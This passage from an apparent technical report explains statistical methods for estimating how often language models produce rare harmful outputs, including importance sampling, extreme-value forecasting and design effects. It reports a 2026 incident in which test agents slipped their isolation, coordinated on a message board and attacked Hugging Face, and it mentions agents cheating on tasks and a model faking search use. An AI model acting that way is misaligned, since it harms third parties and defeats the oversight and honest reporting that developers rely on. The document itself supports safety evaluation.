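$$Q(c)=\sum_x p(x\mid c)\,h(x;c)=\sum_x q(x\mid c)\,\frac{p(x\mid c)}{q(x\mid c)}\,h(x;c).$$

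The second sum is an average over the altered model's outputs, so the developer can estimate it from $k$ of them:

$$\hat Q(c)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i;c).$$

If the altered model is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write a given harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. As long as the altered model can produce every harmful output that the original can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true query risk.

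Suppose the query risk is 1 in 10,000 and the altered model answers harmfully 20% of the time. In the ideal case, every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely as under the original model. Among 500 samples, the developer should expect 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, which equals the query risk. The typical error is about 9%, and direct sampling would need about 1.25 million samples for the same accuracy.

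Real savings are much smaller because the weights vary. An answer's weight is the product of one factor per token, so a 5% difference per token compounds to a factor of about 17,000 over 200 tokens. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain that the estimate can fail badly if the altered model rarely produces some of the harmful outputs.

Suppose half of the query risk comes from a kind of answer that the altered model gives only once in 100,000 samples. About 99.5% of runs of 500 samples will miss it and give an estimate of about half the true value. In the other 0.5%, a single such answer with a weight of 5 will push the estimate to about 1%, which is 100 times too high. These rare overestimates offset the many underestimates, so the estimates are right on average.

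Angell and colleagues tested the method on the 313 harmful requests and five open models described earlier. They compared its estimates with direct estimates from the 10,000 ordinary samples per request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one output without random sampling | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
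| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples changed which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 samples per request, it gave them to more.

The researchers then used importance sampling to estimate each query risk from 1,000 answers by an altered model. The results generally agreed with the direct estimates and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for similar accuracy. About 500 samples were enough for query risks of around 1 in 10,000. The researchers also tried the method on flattery and fabrication, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size and helped most when the fault was rare.

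This comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. At a query risk of 1 in 10,000, the direct method should find one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. If it finds exactly one, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800. The researchers also had to leave out requests for which the direct method found no harmful answers, which made up 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B.

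Yang and colleagues tested estimates of much smaller probabilities, using events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as whether particular tokens appear in a text. They estimated more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, with their own version of importance sampling and two small models. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates with the smaller model, each using 128 samples, typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Importance sampling can therefore work at these probabilities, though this test didn't require a grader to judge whether an answer was harmful.

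Errors in judging harm are a serious problem because importance sampling estimates how often the grader flags an answer, which may differ from how often answers are harmful. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, then with 10,000 samples per request it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Grader errors could therefore account for much of the 74% figure for Llama-3.1-8B.

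The results for Olmo-3-7B make it less likely that false flags explain Llama's 74%. If false flags occurred equally often for every request, a rate of 1 in 50,000 would produce all of Olmo's 17.9%, but producing Llama's 74% would take a rate about seven times as high. The same grader might still make more mistakes with one model's style than with another's, so people would need to check the flagged answers.

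Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's weights, both to alter the model and to compute the probabilities. The developer has this access, but outside auditors of a commercial model usually don't. Yang and colleagues add that building the altered model requires examples of the harmful behavior, which are hard to find when the behavior is rare.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one. They start many answers, pause at intervals, and group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in harm. They then copy answers from the groups that seem riskier, drop some from the crowded groups, and adjust the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

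Suppose 1,000 unfinished answers have a weight of 0.001 each, and 10 of them look likely to become harmful. Researchers could replace those 10 with 500 copies that have a weight of 0.00002 each, and reduce the other 990 to 500 answers with a weight of 0.00198 each. If 25 of the copies become harmful and none of the other answers do, the estimated query risk is 25 × 0.00002, or 1 in 2,000. At that risk, 1,000 ordinary samples would contain an average of only 0.5 harmful answers.

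A poor guess about which answers are promising makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. A developer can also reuse the samples after changing the definition of harm, whereas an altered model built for the old definition might rarely produce outputs that are harmful only under the new one. Liu and colleagues still need access to the model's internal activations to group the unfinished answers.

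### Forecasting the riskiest query

A developer who has measured the query risk of a few thousand queries may want to know about the worst one that users will send after release. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 exceeds some danger level, such as a query risk of 10%. The chance that 10,000 independent queries include at least one of these is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%.$$

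With 30,000 queries the chance is 95%, which is the rule of three in reverse. More generally, if $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries whose risk is at most $\tau$, the formula for $n$ independent queries is

$$\mathbb{P}\Bigl(\max_{1\le i\le n}Q(c_i)>\tau\Bigr)=1-F(\tau)^n.$$

The probability that a model receives a dangerous query is higher than the probability that it receives one and causes harm by answering it. If a query has a 10% risk of a harmful answer, a model that receives it once has a 90% chance of answering harmlessly.

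Angell and colleagues used this formula in the test described earlier, where they predicted the worst query risk among 70% of their rewritten requests from the other 30%. They seem to have divided the rewrites individually, in which case the chance that a request had none of its 25 rewrites among the 30% was $0.7^{25}$, or about 1 in 7,500. A stricter test would have kept all the rewrites of each request together, so that the predictions had to cover new topics. The predictions would probably have been less accurate.

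A developer can't estimate $F(\tau)$ by counting if no measured query exceeds $\tau$. The count would give a probability of zero however many queries users sent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, fill this gap with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods larger than any on record. They convert each query risk into a score,

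$$\psi(c)=-\log\bigl(-\log Q(c)\bigr),$$

and assume that among the riskiest queries there is a straight-line relationship between a score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it:

$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b.$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that 1 query in $n$ exceeds. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extend the line to a larger $n$.

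On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the highest risk by a constant factor. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest risk is $10^{-6}$ and the highest is $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, so the forecast divides it by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Highest query risk to expect |
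|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues assumed a straight line partly by analogy with the way language models improve during training. Extreme value theory shows that the largest values from many kinds of distributions follow one of three patterns, and a straight line on this scale corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

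To test the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They ran the queries on two of Anthropic's Claude models and the base versions of both, which had not gone through safety training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the risks in the sample, rather than using only the highest ten. The table shows the average errors, calculated on a logarithmic scale and converted into factors.

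| What they forecast | Typical error, extreme value method | Typical error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest query risk | factor of 50 | factor of 240 |
| Share of queries above a danger level | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance that the harmful output occurs at least once | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |

For the highest query risk, 72% of the extreme value forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The extreme value method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, so it erred on the side of caution more often. For forecasts about 10,000 queries, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 reduced the typical error from a factor of about 140 to about 19.

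Most of these tests used a stand-in for query risk, because sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much compute. The researchers chose one harmful sentence for each substance and computed the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. This probability leaves out the many other wordings in which a model can reveal the same information.

Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 10,000 queries with 100 to 500 sampled answers each. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term for the substance. Their estimates of the highest query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5. This test was easier, though, because even assuming that no query would exceed the highest risk in the sample was off by only a factor of 3.

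The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the sampled ones. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may change their queries in response to the model and that people may start using it for new purposes. They tested jumps of at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to one day of ChatGPT traffic takes more than six. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the same forecasting method to the highest risk scores of agents that are not language models.

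### Reaching rare behavior in stages

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) distinguishes methods that estimate how likely a rare output is for one fixed query from methods that estimate how often a rare event occurs across many inputs. An outside auditor may need the second kind but lack access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) offers a method of this kind that needs only prompts and replies.

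Their method, sequential Monte Carlo, divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. If $F_1,\dots,F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

$$\mathbb{P}(F_m)=\mathbb{P}(F_1)\times\mathbb{P}(F_2\mid F_1)\times\cdots\times\mathbb{P}(F_m\mid F_{m-1}).$$

The researchers used the method to estimate how often a prompt causes a model to generate at least 20,000 tokens. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 set to high reasoning effort, they started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest replies, all of at least 878 tokens. They made small changes to these prompts to get 900 more tests, rejecting any change that brought the reply below 878 tokens. The top tenth of the new set reached 1,719 tokens, and the top tenth of the next set reached 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% of replies reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore

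$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.335\approx\frac{1}{3{,}000}.$$

This took 3,700 tests, a number in which we would expect direct sampling to find about one such reply. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%. Across ten open models tested with the same prompts, the estimates ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

These figures depend heavily on the prompts. Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts by turning random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B produced more than 20,000 tokens 54.5% of the time with prompts from its own vocabulary, but 0.93% of the time with prompts from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B. In other cases, changing the surrogate also moved the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. The researchers say that their results are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". A developer with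 records of real queries could start from those instead, but would need a way to vary them slightly while keeping them realistic.

The method also needs a measure of severity that rises gradually. Length works well because a reply of 8,000 tokens is part of the way to 20,000. Eshra and colleagues also tested repetitive text, but they didn't test dangerous content. An agent's milder failures may give no sign that it is getting closer to deleting a customer's database. Yang and colleagues make a similar argument about events with a yes-or-no definition. In their comparison, the method of Dorman and colleagues, which searches by making small changes to outputs, found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

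Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates against direct sampling in four cases, with five runs each. In every case, the average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They don't claim their estimates are accurate for events too rare to check this way, where a developer would most need the method.

### Ranking contexts and ranking answers

Of these methods, importance sampling and Liu and colleagues' weighted sampling are the most useful for ranking contexts with clean records. Suppose two contexts have each produced 1,000 harmless outputs. Both have a raw rate of zero and, by the rule of three, an upper bound of about 1 in 333. Importance sampling might estimate one query risk at 1 in 2,000 and the other at 1 in 10 million, so the developer should investigate the first. A 16-fold error in each estimate wouldn't change that order, but it could easily reverse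 the order of two contexts with risks of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000.

The number of samples needed limits how many contexts a developer can rank this way. At 500 samples each, a million contexts would require 500 million extra answers. A developer could instead use group rates or a classifier to choose a few thousand contexts and estimate the query risk of only those.

Extreme value forecasts can rank sources of queries. Jones and colleagues used them to decide which of two models should generate test queries on a fixed budget, when one could generate more queries and the other wrote better ones. The forecasts correctly predicted which model would find the riskier query in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that found it more often. When the two models' highest risks differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

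None of the estimates can rank two answers to the same context, because both have the same query risk. In the earlier example of the deceptive email, a more precise estimate might change the query risk from 1% to 1.1% for both the refusal and the other reply.

Importance sampling produces a separate ratio for each answer, and an answer that the altered model is far more likely to give than the original may well be suspicious. Angell and colleagues use these ratios only to compute averages, and rely on a grader to decide which answers are harmful. To use the ratio as a risk score, a developer would have to test it on labeled outputs, like any other classifier.

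## When outputs depend on one another

The upper bounds for clean records assume that outputs are independent, meaning that learning whether one output is harmful doesn't change the probability that any other is. Real outputs rarely meet this condition. If a company sends a model the same request 10,000 times and gets 10,000 harmless replies, the developer learns a lot about that request but very little about other requests.

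Several things can make outputs depend on one another. Outputs from the same context have the same query risk. In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the context for the next one, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. One user with bad intentions may send hundreds of requests. An app may wrap every request in the same template, so a flaw in the template affects all the replies. All of a model's outputs also come from the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a gap in its safety training can cause harm in unrelated conversations. Agents that read each other's messages can also spread a harmful plan.

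### Independence and exchangeability

Outputs can be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose that 1 user in 2,000 makes requests that lead to harm 20% of the time, that the other users never cause harm, and that all users send equally many requests. The base rate is then 1 in 10,000. If the first output a developer reads from a user is harmful, the user must be a risky one, and the risk of each of that user's other outputs rises to 20%. The outputs are therefore far from independent, but they are exchangeable because a harmful output followed by a harmless one is as likely as the reverse.

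De Finetti's theorem, mentioned earlier, says that every endless exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes has this structure, with an unknown harm rate $\theta$ that all the outputs share. The probability of any particular sequence with $k$ harmful outputs among $n$ is

$$\int_0^1\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,dF(\theta),$$

where the distribution $F$ describes the uncertainty about the rate. If the developer knew the rate, the outputs would be independent. They are dependent only because the rate is unknown, which makes each output evidence about the rate and therefore about the other outputs.

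Whether outputs count as independent therefore depends on what is being estimated. Repeated runs of one context are independent evidence about its query risk, but poor evidence about the population because they cover only one context. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the difference by having 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. Treating all the runs as independent typically made the confidence interval half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. For performance on the same 99 problems, the interval was about twice as wide as it should have been.

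The turns of a conversation may not be exchangeable. If one harmful reply makes the next more likely to be harmful, neighboring turns will resemble each other more than distant ones do. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that a standard model with one shared effect per group assumes that all pairs within the group are equally correlated. If the model's uncertainty estimate differs from one calculated directly from the data, this assumption may be wrong. A developer can avoid the problem by counting each conversation as a single observation.

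### The design effect

Suppose a developer has sorted $N$ outputs into groups of $n_g$ outputs each. Every harm label has variance $\sigma^2$, labels in the same group have correlation $\rho$, and labels in different groups are independent. The variance of the number of harmful outputs in a group is the sum of $n_g$ variances and $n_g(n_g-1)$ covariances:

$$n_g\sigma^2+n_g(n_g-1)\rho\sigma^2=n_g\sigma^2\bigl[1+(n_g-1)\rho\bigr].$$

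With independent outputs the variance would be $n_g\sigma^2$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of outputs by it gives the effective sample size:

$$D=1+(n_g-1)\rho,\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{D}.$$

For 100,000 outputs in 1,000 groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.2 between outputs in the same group, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the effective sample size is about 4,800. If none of the outputs is harmful, using 4,800 instead of 100,000 in the rule of three raises the upper bound on the harm rate from 1 in 33,000 to about 1 in 1,600.

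Collecting more outputs from the same groups helps little, because a group is never worth more than $1/\rho$ independent outputs. With a correlation of 0.2, that limit is five. If the developer instead labeled two outputs from each of 50,000 groups, the design effect would be 1.2 and the effective sample size about 83,000.

For rare harms, the correlation has a simple interpretation. If $m$ is the base rate and one output in a group is harmful, the probability that another output in the group is harmful is

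$$\mathbb{P}(\text{second harmful}\mid\text{first harmful})=m+\rho(1-m).$$

When $m$ is tiny, this is close to $\rho$ unless $\rho$ is tiny too. The correlation is therefore about 0.2 in the example with 1 risky user in 2,000. A developer with groups of similar size can estimate the correlation by taking confirmed harmful outputs, drawing another output at random from each one's group, and calculating the fraction of these second outputs that are harmful.

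### Clean records need more than a correlation

The bound of 1 in 1,600 is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while a bound from a clean record depends on the probability of seeing no harm. Groups can vary in different ways that all give a correlation of 0.2 but lead to very different bounds.

| How harm rates vary between the 1,000 groups | 95% upper bound on the overall rate |
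|---|---|
| A few groups have a rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of zero | 1 in 1,700 |
| Rates follow a beta distribution | 1 in 4,500 |
| A few always-harmful groups cause a fifth of the harm, and the rest is spread evenly | 1 in 27,000 |

The first pattern is close to the worst case for this correlation, so the design effect gives a cautious bound here. A group with a 20% rate would almost certainly produce a harmful output within 100 tries. If the record is clean, then probably fewer than 3 in 1,000 groups have such a rate. Multiplying that share by 20% puts the risk they add to a single output below about 1 in 1,700.

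The second row comes from the beta-binomial model used earlier for partial pooling. In that model the correlation is $1/(w+1)$, where $w$ is the weight of the prior, so a correlation of 0.2 means a weight of 4. The probability that a group has no harmful outputs is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{n_g-1}\left(1-\frac{wm}{w+j}\right).$$

The bound is the value of $m$ at which 1,000 groups would all be clean 5% of the time.

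The developer can't tell from a clean record which pattern is right or how strong the correlation is, because the record contains no harmful outputs that could cluster. The developer has to take the correlation from a similar but more common harm, or calculate the bound for several plausible values. If every group were either entirely harmful or entirely harmless, 100,000 clean outputs would rule out only rates above about 1 in 330.

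Once the record contains harmful outputs from several groups, a beta-binomial model can estimate the base rate and the correlation together. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) applies this model to test questions grouped by task, and warns that intervals based on a normal approximation fail on such data.

Another option is to resample whole groups, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. The computer draws groups at random, with some appearing several times and others not at all, and recalculates the harm rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the rate is. This method doesn't assume a beta distribution or equal correlations within groups. However, if the record contains no harmful outputs, every resample has a harm rate of zero, so the method can't measure the uncertainty.

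Resampling whole groups can also be unreliable when most of the harm comes from one group. Suppose a million outputs include 100 harmful ones, 80 from one user and one each from 20 others. About 37% of resamples would leave out the user with 80 and give a rate of around 20 per million. Another 37% would include that user once and give about 100, and 18% would include them twice and give about 180. With only one such user in the data, the developer can't tell how common such users are.

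When harms are rare, the variance of the total number of harmful outputs is roughly the sum of the squares of each user's count, which here is $80^2+20=6{,}420$. The typical error is therefore about 80% of the rate, compared with 10% if the 100 harmful outputs were independent. The estimate is about as precise as one based on $100^2/6{,}420$, or 1.6, independent harmful outputs.

### Dependence in tests of language models

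Published measurements of this dependence mostly concern right and wrong answers in tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors that account for groups of related questions with ones that ignore them. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, accounting for the groups made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The design effect is the square of this ratio, so DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10.

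Questions built from a shared template can be even more alike. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule averaged 0.90 across 30 models, which gave a design effect of about 40. Thousands of questions were worth only about 130 independent ones, so accounting for the correlation widened the confidence interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

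Repeated answers to the same question also add little information. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval for new problems by only 14%.

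These correlations shouldn't be used for rare harms. A model that can't solve a programming problem usually fails every time, but a context that produced one harmful output may have a very low query risk. In the earlier example, the 100 harmful outputs could have come from 1,000 contexts with a query risk of 0.1 or from a million contexts with a query risk of 0.0001. The correlation between repeated runs of a context is about 0.1 in the first case and zero in the second. The developer could tell which case is closer to the truth by rerunning the contexts that produced the confirmed harmful outputs.

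Different models' answers are not necessarily independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

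*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models fail together by dividing the number of cases in which both give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Looking only at cases in which both are wrong would not show this, because the two models might rarely be wrong on the same question.

Evidence about open-ended answers is less clear. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers to a query came from about eight models on average. It also reported that metaphors about time fell into two main clusters, one comparing time to a river.

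*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the two clusters and argues that much of the measured similarity arises because the answers respond to the same prompt. Some similarity remained after the analysis accounted for this. A developer who groups outputs by context has already allowed for the effect of the prompt. Similar wording also doesn't mean two outputs are equally harmful.

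### Graders that make the same mistakes

Shared errors are a particular problem when several automated graders label the same output. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten graders had an average correlation of 0.21, so their votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Sixteen graders were equivalent to 4.7. On a safety dataset, an average of 6.3 correct votes was equivalent to 2.4 independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.52 between five models, which made their verdicts on each software package equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

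Asking the same grader again is usually less informative than asking a different one. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. Ten identical verdicts from one grader may therefore be little better than a single verdict.

Suppose three graders each wrongly flag 1% of harmless outputs. If their errors are independent, all three will flag about one harmless output in a million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and follow a beta-binomial model, all three will flag about 3,400 in a million. A developer who treated a unanimous verdict as proof would then conclude that a million outputs included thousands of harmful ones, even if only 100 were harmful.

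A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

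A grader can also share the mistakes of the model it is grading. Kim and colleagues found that treating one model's answers as correct overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers that matched that model's own counted as right. A developer using a related model as a grader might likewise miss harms that its own model fails to recognize, so people need to check some of the outputs that the grader passes.

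### Agents that read each other's messages

When agents communicate while producing their outputs, those outputs become dependent on one another. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested this in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, using groups of eight copies of one model. The copies received private briefs about how to divide a budget, then talked in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after these conversations, they took a ten-question personality test unrelated to the budget.

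The answers of copies that talked changed more than those of copies that had the same briefs but didn't talk, by about 0.92 points summed over five personality traits. But copies that wrote private notes instead of talking showed about three-quarters of this extra change. The remaining effect of having a partner was small enough that it could be due to chance.

A change in the average answer also doesn't prove that the agents became dependent, since each could have changed separately. The correlation between agents in the same group, which ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, is more direct evidence. Even at 0.13, eight agents would provide only about as much information as four independent ones. Zheng and colleagues recommend counting each group as one observation, which is cautious given these small correlations.

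A much more extreme case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research and described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

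The agents' decisions were connected. After one agent reported a way in, the share of the message board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within a day. The investigators sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received tasks, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinator.

An observer who wants the harm rate for this incident can get very different answers by counting different things.

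| What the observer counts | Share involved in the attack |
|---|---|
| Messages and files on the board on the afternoon of July 11 | about 60% |
| The 533 agents already on the board for at least four hours before the attack | over 90% |
| All agents that used the board (about 1,200) | about 58% |
| All agents launched, if there were at least 20,000 | at most 3.5% |
| Connected groups of agents | 1 of 1 |

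If the 1,200 agents had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% rate would extend only about three percentage points on each side. But the next test might have no message board, and perhaps none of the agents would then attack anything. To predict how often such attacks will happen, a developer should count the whole connected group as one observation. One attack in one group is compatible with any rate from about 2.5% to 100%.

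Ten tests with 1,000 agents each and no observed harm would rule out harm rates above about 1 in 3,300 if all 10,000 agents were independent. If the agents in each test could influence one another, the ten tests would rule out only group attacks that happen in more than 26% of tests.

Smaller units are still useful for other decisions. A developer must score individual actions to interrupt an attack. Deciding which records to read afterwards requires a score for each agent's completed run, since hundreds of agents used the board without joining the attack. A discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong quotes one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and decided not to participate.

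The incident is weak evidence about the models the public uses. METR attributes about 95% of the activity to one research model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not intended for release. The test also gave many agents tasks they could not solve in the permitted way, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records and warns that these agents made mistakes, so the exact counts are uncertain.

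Whether agents' outputs are independent depends partly on the computer system, so a developer can't assume independence just because the agents were meant to be kept apart. If several agents use the same server or storage, the developer should check whether they can leave information there for each other. If they can, the developer should group their outputs when estimating risk.

### What one confirmed harm says about related outputs

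Dependence makes rates less certain, but it also helps a developer find more harmful outputs. After a person confirms that an output is harmful, the estimated risk of another output in the same group should rise to the conditional probability given earlier. The table assumes a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Correlation within the group | Risk of a related output after one confirmed harm | Design effect in groups of 100 |
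|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 5,000 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 910 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 99 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 5 | 20.8 |

A correlation of 0.001 hardly affects the precision of the overall rate, but it makes related outputs 11 times as likely to be harmful after one confirmed harm. A developer who ignored it because the design effect was near 1 would miss one of the best clues about which outputs to read next. At a correlation of 0.2, the developer would read the related outputs before even the flagged outputs in the riskier group from the earlier example, which had an 8.3% chance of being harmful.

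Developers often can't tell which other outputs share the cause of a harmful one. A harmful reply may come from the same user as 50 other outputs and the same template as 5,000. If the user caused the harm, the developer should read the 50 first, but if the template caused it, all 5,000 should get a higher risk score.

Reading a few related outputs can help identify the cause. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the user was the cause, in which case 20% of the user's other outputs would be harmful. Otherwise, almost none would be. Each of the user's 50 other outputs then has a risk of about 10%. If the developer reads ten of them and finds no harm, the chance that the user was the cause falls to about 10%, and the risk of each remaining output falls to about 2%. The developer might then read the outputs that share the template.

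Sometimes a confirmed harm shouldn't raise the scores of related outputs relative to others. If the developer has already measured a context's query risk precisely, another harmful output from that context barely changes the estimate. If outputs share only the model's weights, a confirmed harm may raise the estimated base rate, but that raises every output's estimated risk and leaves their order almost unchanged.

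Evidence about the output itself can also outweigh evidence from related outputs. If the developer reads the output and sees that it is a refusal, they should lower the output's risk score to nearly zero, even if every other reply to the same request was harmful.

Copies of an output can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If an app stores a harmful reply and sends it 50 times, all 50 may need to be withdrawn, but they don't provide 50 independent reasons to suspect the user's other outputs. Automated flags can mislead in the same way, because a grader that misclassifies a template may flag every reply that uses it. A person should check at least one flagged reply before the developer raises the whole group's scores.

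The developer's response to a harm can also make past outputs a poor guide to future ones. If a faulty template caused the harm and the developer repairs it, outputs from before the repair should keep their higher scores, because they may still contain harm that nobody has found. New outputs from the repaired template shouldn't automatically get those scores.

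## When the model is updated

Repairing a template makes old outputs a poor guide to a few thousand new ones, but a new version of the model can make them a poor guide to all new outputs. The developer then has many outputs from the version people have stopped using and few or none from the new one. How useful the old record still is depends on what changed.

### What an update changes

Old harm rates can become inaccurate because users send different contexts or because the model answers the same contexts differently. Changes to the model's tools, the grader, or the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) can also make them inaccurate.

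| What changed | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| The mix of contexts | New weights for the old outputs |
| The model's behavior in the same contexts | New answers to the old contexts |
| The system prompt or tools | New runs with the new prompt or tools |
| The grader | New labels for the old outputs |

If only the mix of contexts has changed, the developer can correct the old rate by counting each old output in proportion to how much more common its context has become:

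$$\hat R_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(c_i)\,h(x_i;c_i),\qquad w(c)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(c)}{p_{\text{old}}(c)}.$$

In the earlier example, network scans made up 5% of a million outputs and accounted for 50 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose they now make up 20%. Each old scan counts four times and every other output counts 0.84 times, so the 100 harmful outputs count as 242. The estimated rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4,100. The risk of a scan is still 1 in 1,000, so the order of the review queue doesn't change.

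This correction assumes that scans are as risky as before, which may be false if the extra requests come from different people. It also can't help with contexts that are missing from the old data, such as scans for hospitals, because there is nothing to reweight.

When the model's behavior changes, most of the old answers stop being useful, though the old contexts still are. In principle, a developer with both models' weights could reweight the old answers by importance sampling. But the estimate would be unreliable for long answers, and the old record may contain no examples of a new fault. Williams and colleagues describe one such fault, "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and reweighting answers without this behavior could not have predicted it.

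A model's behavior can change even if its overall harm rate doesn't. Suppose all the old version's harmful outputs were network scans, and the new version produces just as many harmful outputs, but all in answers about medicines. The old overall rate is still right, but a developer who ranks outputs by the old group rates will send reviewers to the scans, which are no longer harmful.

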